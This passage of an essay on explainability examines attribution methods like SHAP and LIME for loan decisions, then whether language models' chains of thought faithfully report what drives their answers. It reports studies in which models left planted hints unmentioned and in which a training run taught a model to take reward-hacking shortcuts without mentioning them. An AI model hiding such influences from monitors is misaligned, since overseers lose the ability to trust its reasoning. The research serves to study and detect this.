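The loan figures show how this can happen. Suppose the applicant owes £40,000, and half the comparison group owes £10,000 and the other half £20,000. The figure of 50 for "income known" is then the average of the scores the model gives to the applicant's income with each of those two debts. Model A might give 70 at £10,000 and 30 at £20,000, while Model B gives 30 at £10,000 and 70 at £20,000. Both average 50, so if the models agree on the other three figures, the applicant gets the same SHAP values from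 either. But paying the debts down to £20,000 would leave the score at 30 under Model A and raise it to 70 under Model B. Model B looks perverse because it scores a £20,000 debt above a £10,000 one, but the SHAP values don't rule it out.

The theorem is about guarantees, so real models may behave better than Model B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested the methods on eight standard datasets and found that they can fail in practice too. They cite a study of clinical trials whose researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the trial's overall result, which does not follow in general. The main exception to the theorem is linear models, which most attribution methods describe correctly.

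Günther and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by asking what the recipient of an explanation learns. A recipient who knows only what kind of model the lender uses can start with every model of that kind that would have given the applicant a 30. The explanation is informative if it narrows down how the lender's model might treat other cases. SHAP values do this for shallow decision trees but not for trees of unlimited size, where no finite number of further explanations would help. Günther and colleagues suspect that a model can have useful explanations of this kind for everyone only if it is already simple, and they prove one version of this. A lender whose model is that simple might do better to publish it.

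The lender is in a stronger position than the applicant because it can run the model as often as it likes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend doing this. For example, the lender could halve the applicant's debts in the input and see directly how the model's output changes. A letter reporting the result would be less impressive than a table of SHAP values, but more useful to the applicant.

### Factors that travel together

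In Peters's example about reoffending, the explanation cites age although the model relies on ethnicity, which is correlated with age in the records. Zerilli considers the reverse error, in which a model uses criminal history and age but has no access to race, and the explanation attributes the high risk score to race. He accepts that this is somewhat misleading but still thinks the explanation is valuable if it predicts the scores accurately, because it reflects a real correlation between race and the factors the model uses.

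An explanation that wrongly lists race as a factor would be valuable to a researcher studying discrimination. It might leave a prisoner's lawyer worse off, because accusing the model of using race would be false, and the real complaint is that criminal history and age stand in for race. In Peters's case, the error would hide the use of ethnicity from the people most entitled to object. Both explanations could predict almost every score in the records and still fail a counterfactual test. For example, changing only the age on the form would not change the output of Peters's model.

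SHAP can make this mistake because of how it handles missing facts. To find the expected score when only the applicant's debt is known, SHAP as Lundberg and Lee define it fills in the other facts from people with the same debt. Suppose a model ignores debt and looks only at postcodes, but people in some postcodes owe more than others. Learning the applicant's debt then changes which postcode we should expect, and therefore the expected score, so debt gets some of the credit. A common shortcut fills in the missing facts from the whole population instead. A factor the model ignores then gets no credit, but the software may run the model on combinations of facts that fit no real person.

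Correlated factors cause another difficulty when a lender retrains its model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such factors can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose that income and rent rise and fall together. Two rounds of training may produce equally accurate models, one of which relies on income and the other on rent. The lender must then accept a ranking that is wrong about one of the models, change the ranking when it retrains, or leave income and rent unranked.

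So an applicant might get the same score from both models but a different main reason from each, with each reason true of the model that produced it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls this the Rashomon problem and observes that even a faithful explanation can be arbitrary. The difference has practical consequences for an applicant deciding whether to move somewhere cheaper.

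### Proving where an explanation came from

A refused applicant may also suspect that the list is unrelated to the model the lender actually uses. Lenders don't like to show their models to outsiders, but cryptography lets outsiders check some things without seeing the model. The lender first publishes a commitment, a short string of characters that ties the lender to one particular model without revealing it. With each letter, the lender then sends a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of data that lets anyone verify that a computation was done correctly without seeing the secret numbers that went into it.

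The proof would establish that the committed model gives this file a score of 30, and that the agreed attribution method, run on the same model and file, gives −12.5 for income and −17.5 for debt. If the method is LIME, the proof also has to cover the random choice of altered copies. The lender then could not make up the list or compute it from a more acceptable model than the one that produced the score. Applicants could also compare their commitments to check that the lender is using the same model for all of them.

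This would be a real gain, but it would not improve the attribution method. The lender could attach a valid proof to the same SHAP values under Model A or Model B, and the applicant would still not know whether to pay down the debts. Stacey could receive a LIME list and a SHAP list that disagree, each with its own proof.

Other doubts concern things outside the computation. The credit bureau may have confused two people, in which case the proof certifies a calculation about the wrong person's debts. An employee may have overridden the score. A cryptographic proof also does not show that the model's criteria are good, since a model that penalised people for liking French film could have a valid proof.

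### Zerilli and the intentional stance

Even if an attribution is accurate, there is a philosophical question about whether "debts −17.5" can be a reason at all. Zerilli argues that such outputs can serve as reasons, drawing on Daniel Dennett's account of how we predict things. We could try to predict a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but it is much easier to treat the computer as a player who knows the rules and wants to win. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. It also gives us an explanation that a chess player can assess, because "it moved the knight to protect the queen" is a claim about whether the move was good.

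Zerilli thinks an explanation is often good enough for judging a decision if it has roughly the form of beliefs and desires and also predicts the system's behaviour. Someone who asks why a council banned tall buildings wants the two or three considerations that weighed with the majority, not scans of the councillors' brains. Zerilli applies this to a neural network that scores prisoners on 80 facts about them. Its "beliefs" are the facts about the prisoner and the generalisations it has learned, and its "desire" is to assign a risk score. He claims only that something in the network plays the same role as these states when we predict what it will do, not that it literally has them. If the network turned out to link a prisoner's Hispanic heritage with criminality, the prisoner could challenge the score without knowing anything more about how the network works.

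Zerilli seems right that simplifying an explanation does not in itself make it misleading. He is replying to critics who object that a simplified explanation cannot be true. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that a completely faithful explanation would simply be the original model. But "The council wanted to protect the park" can be true even though it leaves out a great deal. Similarly, the claim that debt lowered this applicant's score may be accurate, even though LIME's linear formula would be false as a description of the whole model.

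Zerilli says that to know why an action was done, we need to know that the cited factors were really operative. He takes this to mean that we could reliably predict the same outcome from them, which is his weaker premise. But a factor can predict an outcome without being operative, as age does in Peters's example. Predictive accuracy is therefore good evidence of faithfulness only if the predictions stay accurate when someone changes the cited factor but not its correlates. Zerilli also defends his standard by comparing machines with people, but this equal opacity argument does not solve the problem, because citing factors that were not operative makes a human explanation unfaithful too.

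The argument also assumes that the system acts in good faith. If a parole officer secretly stood to benefit from a prisoner's release, knowing the officer's views on reoffending would not help us predict the decision. Zerilli thinks we can ignore this possibility for supervised systems, because they learn to reproduce labelled examples and are too unsophisticated to have ulterior motives. That is plausible for a credit-scoring system, although the people who chose the labels may have motives of their own.

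Zerilli does not claim that a correct list settles the matter. He discusses a system that associated asthma with recovery from pneumonia. Asthmatic patients probably recovered more often because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A list that linked asthma to lower risk would be faithful to the system, but a doctor who took it as a reason to treat asthmatic patients less urgently could do serious harm. Judging a factor's merit requires outside knowledge that sometimes nobody has.

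### Can reason explanations be made to fit?

*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) describes a personnel manager, Herbert, who thinks an applicant called April should be shortlisted. She has more relevant experience than most, excellent grades from Yale and a useful foreign language, but the hiring system leaves her out. It may be biased against April, who is a Black woman, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so whatever he decides will be arbitrary, and Baum and colleagues doubt that we can hold him directly responsible for it. He needs to be able to compare the system's reasons with his own.

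To make sense of a system's reasons, they loosen the usual definition of a motivating reason so that it does not require any awareness. On their functional account, a system's motivating reason is information that plays a certain role in determining its output. They acknowledge three obstacles to finding such reasons:

- The system may not go through anything like a decision process.
- If there is one, it may be spread across many artificial neurons where nobody can get at it.
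- Even if researchers could get at it, people might not be able to understand it.

They propose that researchers could approximate the system with a simpler one that makes much the same recommendations in similar cases and is designed so that we can properly attribute reasons to it. They mention LIME as a method that already does something similar. But they also say that a reason explanation should cite information that actually contributed to the recommendation, not a confabulation. This requirement is in tension with their proposal, because a simpler system can match the original's recommendations while relying on other information, so its reasons may not be the original's. On the functional account, attributing reasons to a system is an empirical matter, and the limits of LIME and SHAP limit the evidence for it.

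Herbert's case also shows a gap in the list itself. Suppose an attribution correctly lists April's grades and languages as factors that counted against her. Herbert would be astonished, but he still could not tell whether the system had found a pattern of people leaving early or was using Yale and the languages as a proxy for something else. He needs to know how the system got from good grades to a recommendation against hiring her, which the list leaves out. A person who objected that her grades were too good could at least add that she would leave within a year.

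Graff thinks that neither of the main theories of reason explanations fits black-box models, and rejects both Zerilli's view and that of Baum and colleagues. The causal theory requires the agent to have a normative attitude, such as taking debts to count against a loan, and Graff finds it unclear how a black-box model's states could amount to one. On the interpretative theory, anyone who explains a decision should be able to answer further questions accurately, such as why the decision-maker thought that debts mattered. The decision-maker must also have concerns and beliefs that we can recognise. Graff concludes that we should treat attributions as causal explanations rather than as reason explanations.

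Part of this dispute is about words. Baum and colleagues drop the requirement of a normative attitude, so Graff's point about causal theories does not refute their account, though it shows how far the account departs from the ordinary notion. Graff's point about further questions is harder to rebut. If an applicant asks why debts above a certain level should count so heavily, the SHAP values contain no answer. Someone at the lender has to supply one, and that reason will be the lender's, not the model's. Taylor likewise finds in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that explanations that give reasons are difficult, perhaps impossible, to get from automated systems.

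A list can still help people justify a decision. Peters argues that explainable AI can provide public justificatory reasons for an opaque system's outputs in science. A researcher who learns which factors a prediction depends on can ask whether those factors support it, even if the system didn't treat them as reasons. But the list must also be accurate for this use.

### What changes with language models

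Zerilli, like Baum and colleagues, was mainly thinking of systems that turn facts about a person into a score or a recommendation. We can also run LIME on a language model by deleting words from the prompt and recording how the probability of the answer "refuse" changes. If "debts" tops the resulting list of words, we know that the word made a difference, but not whether the size of the debts did.

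Other methods trace an answer to concepts inside the model or to documents in its training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that all these methods can succeed in principle, but that standard practice doesn't guarantee they will. Developers train the model to predict well, and nothing in that training ties its predictions to the variables in the explanation.

Language models strengthen one part of Zerilli's argument and weaken another. The intentional stance works very well on them, since it is easy to predict a chatbot by treating it as someone who has read the question and wants to answer it. But the assumption of good faith does not carry over. Zerilli limited the argument to supervised systems, and developers now also train language models by rewarding outputs that score well, which can favour pleasing answers over accurate ones. Even if such a model has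 no beliefs or motives, we cannot assume that it is only applying what it has learned about credit.

The functional account carries over more easily, because information in a prompt can help determine an answer. Graff's objection has to change, because a language model, unlike a list of factors, can respond to an applicant who asks why debts matter. It can produce a sensible paragraph about the risk of default, and another if the applicant is not satisfied. But Graff's standard requires those answers to be accurate about the decision-maker, so even a fluent reply must match what produced the refusal.

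## Do language models' stated reasons match what drives their answers?

Suppose the lender replaces its scoring system with a language model, gives it each applicant's file and asks whether to approve the loan. The model answers "refuse" for our applicant. The lender can get a reason in two ways. It can ask afterwards why the model gave that answer, which produces a self-explanation, or it can tell the model to reason in writing before answering, which produces a chain of thought. Both may be fluent paragraphs about debts, and the applicant might not be able to tell them apart. But only the chain of thought can have influenced the refusal, because the self-explanation is written after the answer.

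### Explanations written after the answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it takes all the text so far, computes how likely each possible token is to come next, and adds one. When the lender asks why it refused the loan, the model repeats this process on a longer text that includes the file, the answer and the question. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, points out that the explanation is therefore "simply another execution" of the model. The model produces a likely reply to the question, such as a sensible remark about debts, without looking up any record of how it reached the first answer.

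*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Part of the computation worked like a lookup table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it had got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the digits and carried the one. Most textbooks explain addition this way, so the model was likely to write it, but its explanation left out the lookup table.

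Sarkar suggests calling such text an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it appears to explain. Sarkar gives the example of the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had replied that they were. Sarkar thinks exoplanations can still be useful, because arguments for and against an answer can help people think about it, but proposes that the software warn users that it cannot explain its own behaviour.

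Sarkar argues that a model's explanation cannot reflect the computation behind its answer if the model has no access to information about that computation. This argument may go slightly too far, because a model that explains itself within the same conversation can access some of that information. It can draw on internal results it computed for the earlier text, and it uses the same trained network for both runs. Experiments are needed to show whether models use this information.

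### Reasoning written before the answer

When a model writes a chain of thought, it computes its answer from text that already includes that reasoning. Researchers can test whether the reasoning affects the answer by editing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. But the text also still contains the applicant's file, so the model might get its answer directly from the file without using the reasoning.

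Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe these as two routes. On one, information passes from the prompt to the reasoning and from there to the answer. The other is a shortcut from the prompt to the answer. Writing P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer, they set three conditions for faithful reasoning:

- It is sufficient if someone who reads only the reasoning can tell what the answer will be. In the notation of information theory, the remaining uncertainty H(A | C) is low.
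- It is complete if the prompt reveals almost nothing more about the answer to someone who has read the reasoning, so that I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- It is necessary if changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Suppose a model writes a paragraph about a loan applicant's debts and concludes that the lender should refuse the loan. The paragraph is sufficient, because any reader could predict the answer from it. It is not necessary if the model would still recommend refusal after someone replaced the paragraph with praise for the applicant's finances. It is incomplete if the applicant's postcode also pushes the model towards refusal but the paragraph does not mention it.

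Reasoning can meet all three conditions and still mislead. If the postcode makes the model describe the debts more harshly, and that description determines the answer, the postcode affects the answer entirely through the reasoning. Similarly, a recruiter might read a CV more strictly because of the applicant's accent. A counterfactual test on the postcode could still detect its influence.

### The planted-hint experiment

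Nobody knows the true cause of a typical answer, so researchers plant one. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, followed what has become the usual procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Count the hint as influential if the model switches to the answer that the hint suggested.
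4. For those cases only, check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The result is a disclosure rate:

disclosure rate = (influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (influenced answers)

Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 questions and the hint changes 200 of the answers. The reasoning mentions the professor in 50 of those 200, so the disclosure rate is 25 per cent. In the other 150, the model argued for an answer it would not have given without the hint, and its argument did not mention the hint. The calculation excludes the 800 answers that the hint did not change, because there was no influence to disclose.

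If we leave out the 800 uninfluenced answers, a model that always wrote "I am following the professor" would have a perfect disclosure rate, although the statement would usually be false. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) prevent this by multiplying two rates and taking the square root. One is the share of influenced answers that a reader of the reasoning correctly identifies as influenced, and the other is the share of uninfluenced answers correctly identified as uninfluenced. The model that always credited the professor would score zero. If the model in our example wrongly credited the professor in 40 of the 800 cases, its score would be √(0.25 × 0.95), or about 49 per cent.

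### How often models disclose a hint

Turpin and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one experiment, they arranged the sample questions in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for new questions too, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the ordering. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues instead altered the reasoning itself in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut it short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased it, and found that the answer depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

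Those models had no special training in reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint, and both usually failed to mention the hints that had influenced them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues rewarded models for exploiting hints during training, the models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

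Young's own study covers 12 open models and 10,276 influenced answers. Disclosure ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size was a poor guide to its rate. Jia and colleagues likewise found a rate of 89.4 per cent in one small model and 54.3 per cent in a somewhat larger one. The kind of hint mattered a good deal in Young's results:

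| What the hint said | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Labels attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The models' explanations acknowledged hints that involved breaking a rule most often and ordinary social pressure least often. This is a problem for the lender, because its files are more likely to contain a colleague's note saying "looks like a no to me" than information obtained by breaking a rule.

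Young found a disclosure rate of 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, almost double the 39 per cent that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the hints in the newer study were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that the two studies judged acknowledgement differently. The method of judging can change the rate a lot. When Young used a second method to classify the same 10,276 answers, the overall rate rose from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent, and one model's rate rose from 68.3 to 98.9 per cent. Disclosure rates are therefore useful for comparing models within one study, but not as estimates of the proportion of a model's reasons that are true.

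A further problem is that final answers usually don't mention the hint. Young searched for telltale words such as "professor" and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the written reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young thinks that the models suppress the acknowledgement. That may be too strong, because a short reply to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning, and a keyword search doesn't distinguish a passing mention from an admission. But a lender that copied the final answer into its letter would usually leave out the hint, even when the model had acknowledged it in its reasoning.

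### Is a chain of thought an explanation at all?

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer unless someone has checked it. They call it faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer, even if it doesn't report every internal computation. They also ask that the reasoning be sound, meaning that it follows proper standards such as logic or law, though they do not strictly require this. It seems better to treat soundness as part of the reasoning's merit rather than its faithfulness, because a model can reason badly and still report that reasoning accurately.

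Hints are only part of the evidence. In one example, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, when the correct length is 13, and a few lines later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other sides. The final answer is right, but it cannot have come from the written steps. In another example, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. Its derivation ended in 4, and an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to find a middle step that would fit.

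Barez and colleagues also reviewed 1,000 recent papers that involve chains of thought. About 21.7 per cent of them, including 14 of the 35 on medical AI, treated the reasoning as an account of how the model works. These figures are estimates, because the team used a language model, GPT-4o, to classify the papers. They would still keep chains of thought for communication and for monitoring models.

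The main reply is that planted hints are an unfair test. A model needs no written steps to copy an answer attributed to a professor, so it is unsurprising that the steps don't affect its answer. If a problem is too hard to solve without writing things down, the answer has to depend on what the model writes. Emmons and colleagues make this point in the title of a 2025 paper, *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*.

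Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how much a model's answers depend on its stated reasoning as tasks get harder. They took questions that a model had answered correctly with several steps of reasoning, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. If the model still reached the right answer, the corrupted step had not determined it. Google's Gemma-2-9B followed the corrupted step to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of cases on school mathematics problems, 22.3 per cent on general exam questions and 40.9 per cent on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The type of error made much less difference than the type of task. The rate was 64.5 per cent when they inserted wrong numbers into long arithmetic problems, which the model found hard.

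A synthetic experiment supports this. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained very small models on two-step sums in arithmetic that wraps round at 97. For example, 2 × 9 − 19 becomes 18 − 19, which gives 96. If the middle step is changed to 30 − 19, a model that reasons step by step will answer 11, while one that skips the step will still answer 96. The models learned to use the middle step when it was usually correct in their training data, and to skip it once errors in that step passed a certain threshold. They were also less likely to skip it when the original sum was longer and therefore harder to do in one go.

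The evidence supports the reply, but only for fairly small models and for one direction of influence. Jia and Mu tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and the pattern was less regular in the one specially trained for reasoning. Human annotators judged the hard-task figure too high, though their own figure was still the highest of the three. Most importantly, Jia and Mu measured whether the text drives the answer, not whether it describes the model's internal computation. A model that follows a corrupted step may be unable to spot the mistake.

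The reply is also least reassuring for the decisions people most want justified. A language model needs written steps for long arithmetic, but it can probably form a view of a loan application as soon as it has read the file, much as a loan officer might. If so, the paragraph about debts could have as little effect on the decision as written working has on the answer to an easy sum.

### CHIVE

With a planted hint, researchers know what the reasoning should mention because they put it there. The influences on a real decision are more varied, and nobody has a list of them. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for causes that no one had planted. Their system, CHIVE, automates counterfactual tests in four stages:

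1. It runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. A second model reads the responses, picks out unexpected behaviour, and writes a yes-or-no question for detecting it.
3. An AI agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, collects new responses each time and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A separate judge scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

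In one case, a user had asked Gemma-3-27B to explain animation code containing a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma said that it returned 2 to 9 or made the equivalent mistake. When the agent renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

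The other edits ruled out rival explanations. The error was just as common when the function appeared without the surrounding code, so the rest of the script had not confused the model. With the names "upper" and "lower", the error occurred about 57 per cent of the time. A comment explaining what the two numbers did reduced it only to 73 per cent. Gemma often traced the arithmetic correctly and then contradicted it in the summary. The apparent cause, which someone reading only its working would not have guessed, was that functions with a "max" and a "min" usually return something between the two.

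Karvonen and colleagues also ran CHIVE on a model that reasons before it answers. In one prompt, the task was to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its reasoning described the show as having been a big hit. But the show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. The shoppers who praised the fabric of the right-hand stockings made much the same mistake.

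An investigation costs one or two dollars in fees for the AI models that carry it out. A lender could afford to run a few hundred on its own decisions, changing the debts, postcodes and notes in the file to see which of them affected the outcome.

### Reading internal activity instead

If a model's stated reasons are unreliable, researchers can look inside the model instead. Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE to test three tools for this. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. A natural-language autoencoder describes that activity in free text, and a sparse autoencoder breaks it down into labelled components.

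Each test item gave a behaviour, its frequency, a proposed edit to the prompt, and the claim that the edit would change the frequency by at least 30 percentage points. An AI predictor read the original conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true, then estimated it again after using a tool up to five times. To keep the answers clear-cut, Karvonen and colleagues included only edits that had changed the frequency by at least 50 points or by no more than 15.

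The scores below are for 1,294 statements about Gemma. Each score is the probability that the predictor rates a true statement higher than a false one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction would score 1.

| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
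| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two made Gemini considerably worse. The tools usually detected both the factor in the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never linked them. Among 479 statements where the edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output included the causal connection for only three.

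In one conversation, a user asked about the goals people set on Twitch, a video-streaming site, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the prompt, where it appeared only as a default setting for a different tool. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions were full of references to famous streamers. With those descriptions, the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference, though it had been right without them.

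The same kinds of tool have done well in earlier tests, where researchers trained a secret into a model and asked others to find it. A trained secret tends to show up as something unrelated to the conversation, whereas the cause of an ordinary mistake is usually already in the prompt, among many other things that had no effect. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their quiz is artificial, because anyone with access to the model could make the edit and see the result instead of predicting it. People need these tools for questions that no edit can settle, such as what a model believes. The poor result is a reason for caution about using the tools on those questions, but it doesn't show that they fail there.

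### Teaching models to predict themselves

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's experiments to train models to predict their own behaviour. They showed each model its own conversations, asked whether a particular edit would have changed its behaviour, and trained it on the measured answers. Two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, became substantially better at predicting the results of new experiments, including some on an unfamiliar type of conversation. Their predictions were about as accurate as those Claude Opus 4.8 made from reading the same conversations.

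The improvement carried over to planted hints, which were not part of the training. In one test, users described a dispute and gave their own opinion about who was to blame. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered "yes" whenever Karvonen and colleagues asked whether it would have judged differently without the opinion. After training, it answered "yes" in 82 per cent of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9 per cent of those where it had not. The larger model always answered "no" before training, and afterwards it answered "yes" in only 11 per cent of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

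Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model trained in this way has private access to its own workings or just learns facts about itself. They trained one model to predict itself and a second model, on the same data, to predict the first. A model with private access should have predicted itself better than the second model did, but neither of the two models they tested this way did so. Other researchers have found such an advantage in narrower experiments with the same pair of models, so the question is still open. But Karvonen and colleagues' results suggest that a model explains itself roughly as a well-informed observer would, which is what Nisbett and Wilson concluded about people.

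Answering "yes" or "no" is also easier than giving a reason. When Karvonen and colleagues trained the models to explain their behaviour in their own words, the explanations helped weak AI predictors but misled strong ones, because they described specific causes with great confidence and were often wrong. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations did help to predict what models would do. They studied classification decisions based on tables of facts, which are closer to a loan application than most chatbot conversations are.

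Hase and Potts train the chain of thought directly. Their method gives the model's reasoning to a second model, which tries to predict how the first would answer a changed version of the question. The method rewards reasoning that makes the prediction possible. If the reasoning fails, the model rewrites it to disclose more about what influenced the answer, then learns from the rewritten version. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a spouse's last doughnut and suggests that it was not. After training, the model argues that it was wrong, then writes "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answers "no". Here, the trained model discloses that it is deferring to the user but still gives the answer the user suggested.

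For planted hints, this raised the combined score described earlier by about 35 percentage points. On one set of questions, the share of influenced answers that a reader could identify rose from 12 to 87 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent. But when Hase and Potts trained models on a more general range of changed questions, the second model's predictions improved by only about 2 points, and on two of the four sets of questions the reasoning did not cause the gain. They saw no transfer between hints and general questions. Even among hints, training on some that argued against an answer raised the score only from 53 to 57 per cent.

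So a model can learn to disclose one kind of influence but not others. CHIVE's training generalised further, perhaps because it drew on thousands of different causes. But it taught models to answer questions about edits and did not make their ordinary reasoning more open. A lender that trained its model to disclose the influence of a colleague's note could not assume that the model would also disclose its use of the postcode.

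### Rewarding reasons for how they look

Both training methods check the model's words against its behaviour. Judging the words alone is much easier, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google did this by accident. The run was meant to penalise shortcuts, which are ways of getting a good score without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results. Google instead applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning.

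The number of shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them more than tripled, from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone monitoring the reasoning would have thought the training was working. Dragan and Popa cite the incident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Training can teach a model to take shortcuts without discussing them even if nothing in the model represents the idea of hiding something. Training makes the model's higher-scoring attempts more likely in future. If reasoning that discusses shortcuts is penalised, the model can avoid the penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by taking them without discussing them. The second often requires a smaller change and keeps whatever reward the shortcut brings, so training can favour it.

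The same could happen to a lender with good intentions. Suppose it discovers that its model's reasoning sometimes mentions postcodes, and it penalises those mentions in training. Soon the model explains every refusal in terms of income and debts. The stated reasons now have more merit. But if postcodes still affect the decisions, the reasons have become less faithful, and the lender has removed the evidence that first alerted it to the problem. Rewarding the model for letters that applicants find convincing would carry a similar risk.

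Hase and Potts's method would break Google's rule, since it also penalises some of what the model writes. However, it discourages the model from hiding influences, because reasoning that hides one makes the model's behaviour harder to predict and so loses the reward. This works only for influences that the changed questions bring out. Jia and colleagues do not judge the text at all. They keep the rewards unchanged and adjust how the model learns from them, so that it has less opportunity to learn direct routes from the prompt to the answer. In their experiments, this made shortcuts more visible in the reasoning.

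The lender's simplest remedy is to test the conduct it wants to change. It can alter the postcode on a file, run the model again and apply the penalty if the decision changes, regardless of the stated reasoning.

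## Can a machine's beliefs be verified?

By changing the postcode on a file and running the model again, a lender can find out whether postcodes affect its refusals. It still won't know whether the model believes what it writes about debts. A short argument concludes that nobody can know this:

1. A stated reason is sincere only if its giver believes it.
2. Nobody can verify what a machine believes.
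3. So nobody can establish that a machine's stated reason is sincere.

Philosophers disagree about whether a justification has to be sincere, but anyone who thinks it does needs to answer this argument. Its second premise could mean that language models have no beliefs, in which case their letters are neither sincere nor insincere, and better instruments would not help. It could also mean that models have beliefs that nobody can discover, or that researchers can gather evidence about a model's beliefs but never enough to be certain. In that last case, it matters how certain we need to be.

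It also matters which belief we are trying to verify. "We refused you because your debts are too high" expresses one belief about the applicant and another about what led to the decision. A model might hold the first belief and have no view about why it answered "refuse". Most research on machine belief concerns plain facts, such as which of two countries is bigger. Experiments on introspection come closer to testing a model's beliefs about its own decisions.

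### What a belief would have to be

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that a chatbot's ability to tell us that Paris is the capital of France isn't enough to show that it knows, and therefore believes, this. We can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but the snow doesn't know anything about wildlife. A model might carry information in the same way.

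Even a state that represents the world need not be a belief. Someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake if it isn't true, but someone who believes it does. Hofweber and colleagues think beliefs are distinctive in that a false one is defective just because it is false. Developers first train a language model to predict how text continues, and its internal states do their job if they improve the predictions, whether or not the states are true. If a lender trained a model only on old refusal letters in which clerks had routinely blamed debts for refusals with other causes, the model would be working perfectly when it reproduced those false reasons.

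Most models get further training in which people rate their answers. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if the raters reward truthfulness, being true can become part of the function of the model's internal states, and those states can then be beliefs. One difficulty is that raters can only reward what seems true to them, and they also reward answers for being concise or elegant. But evolution did not select human brains purely for truth either, so training that rewards other qualities besides truth does not seem to rule out beliefs.

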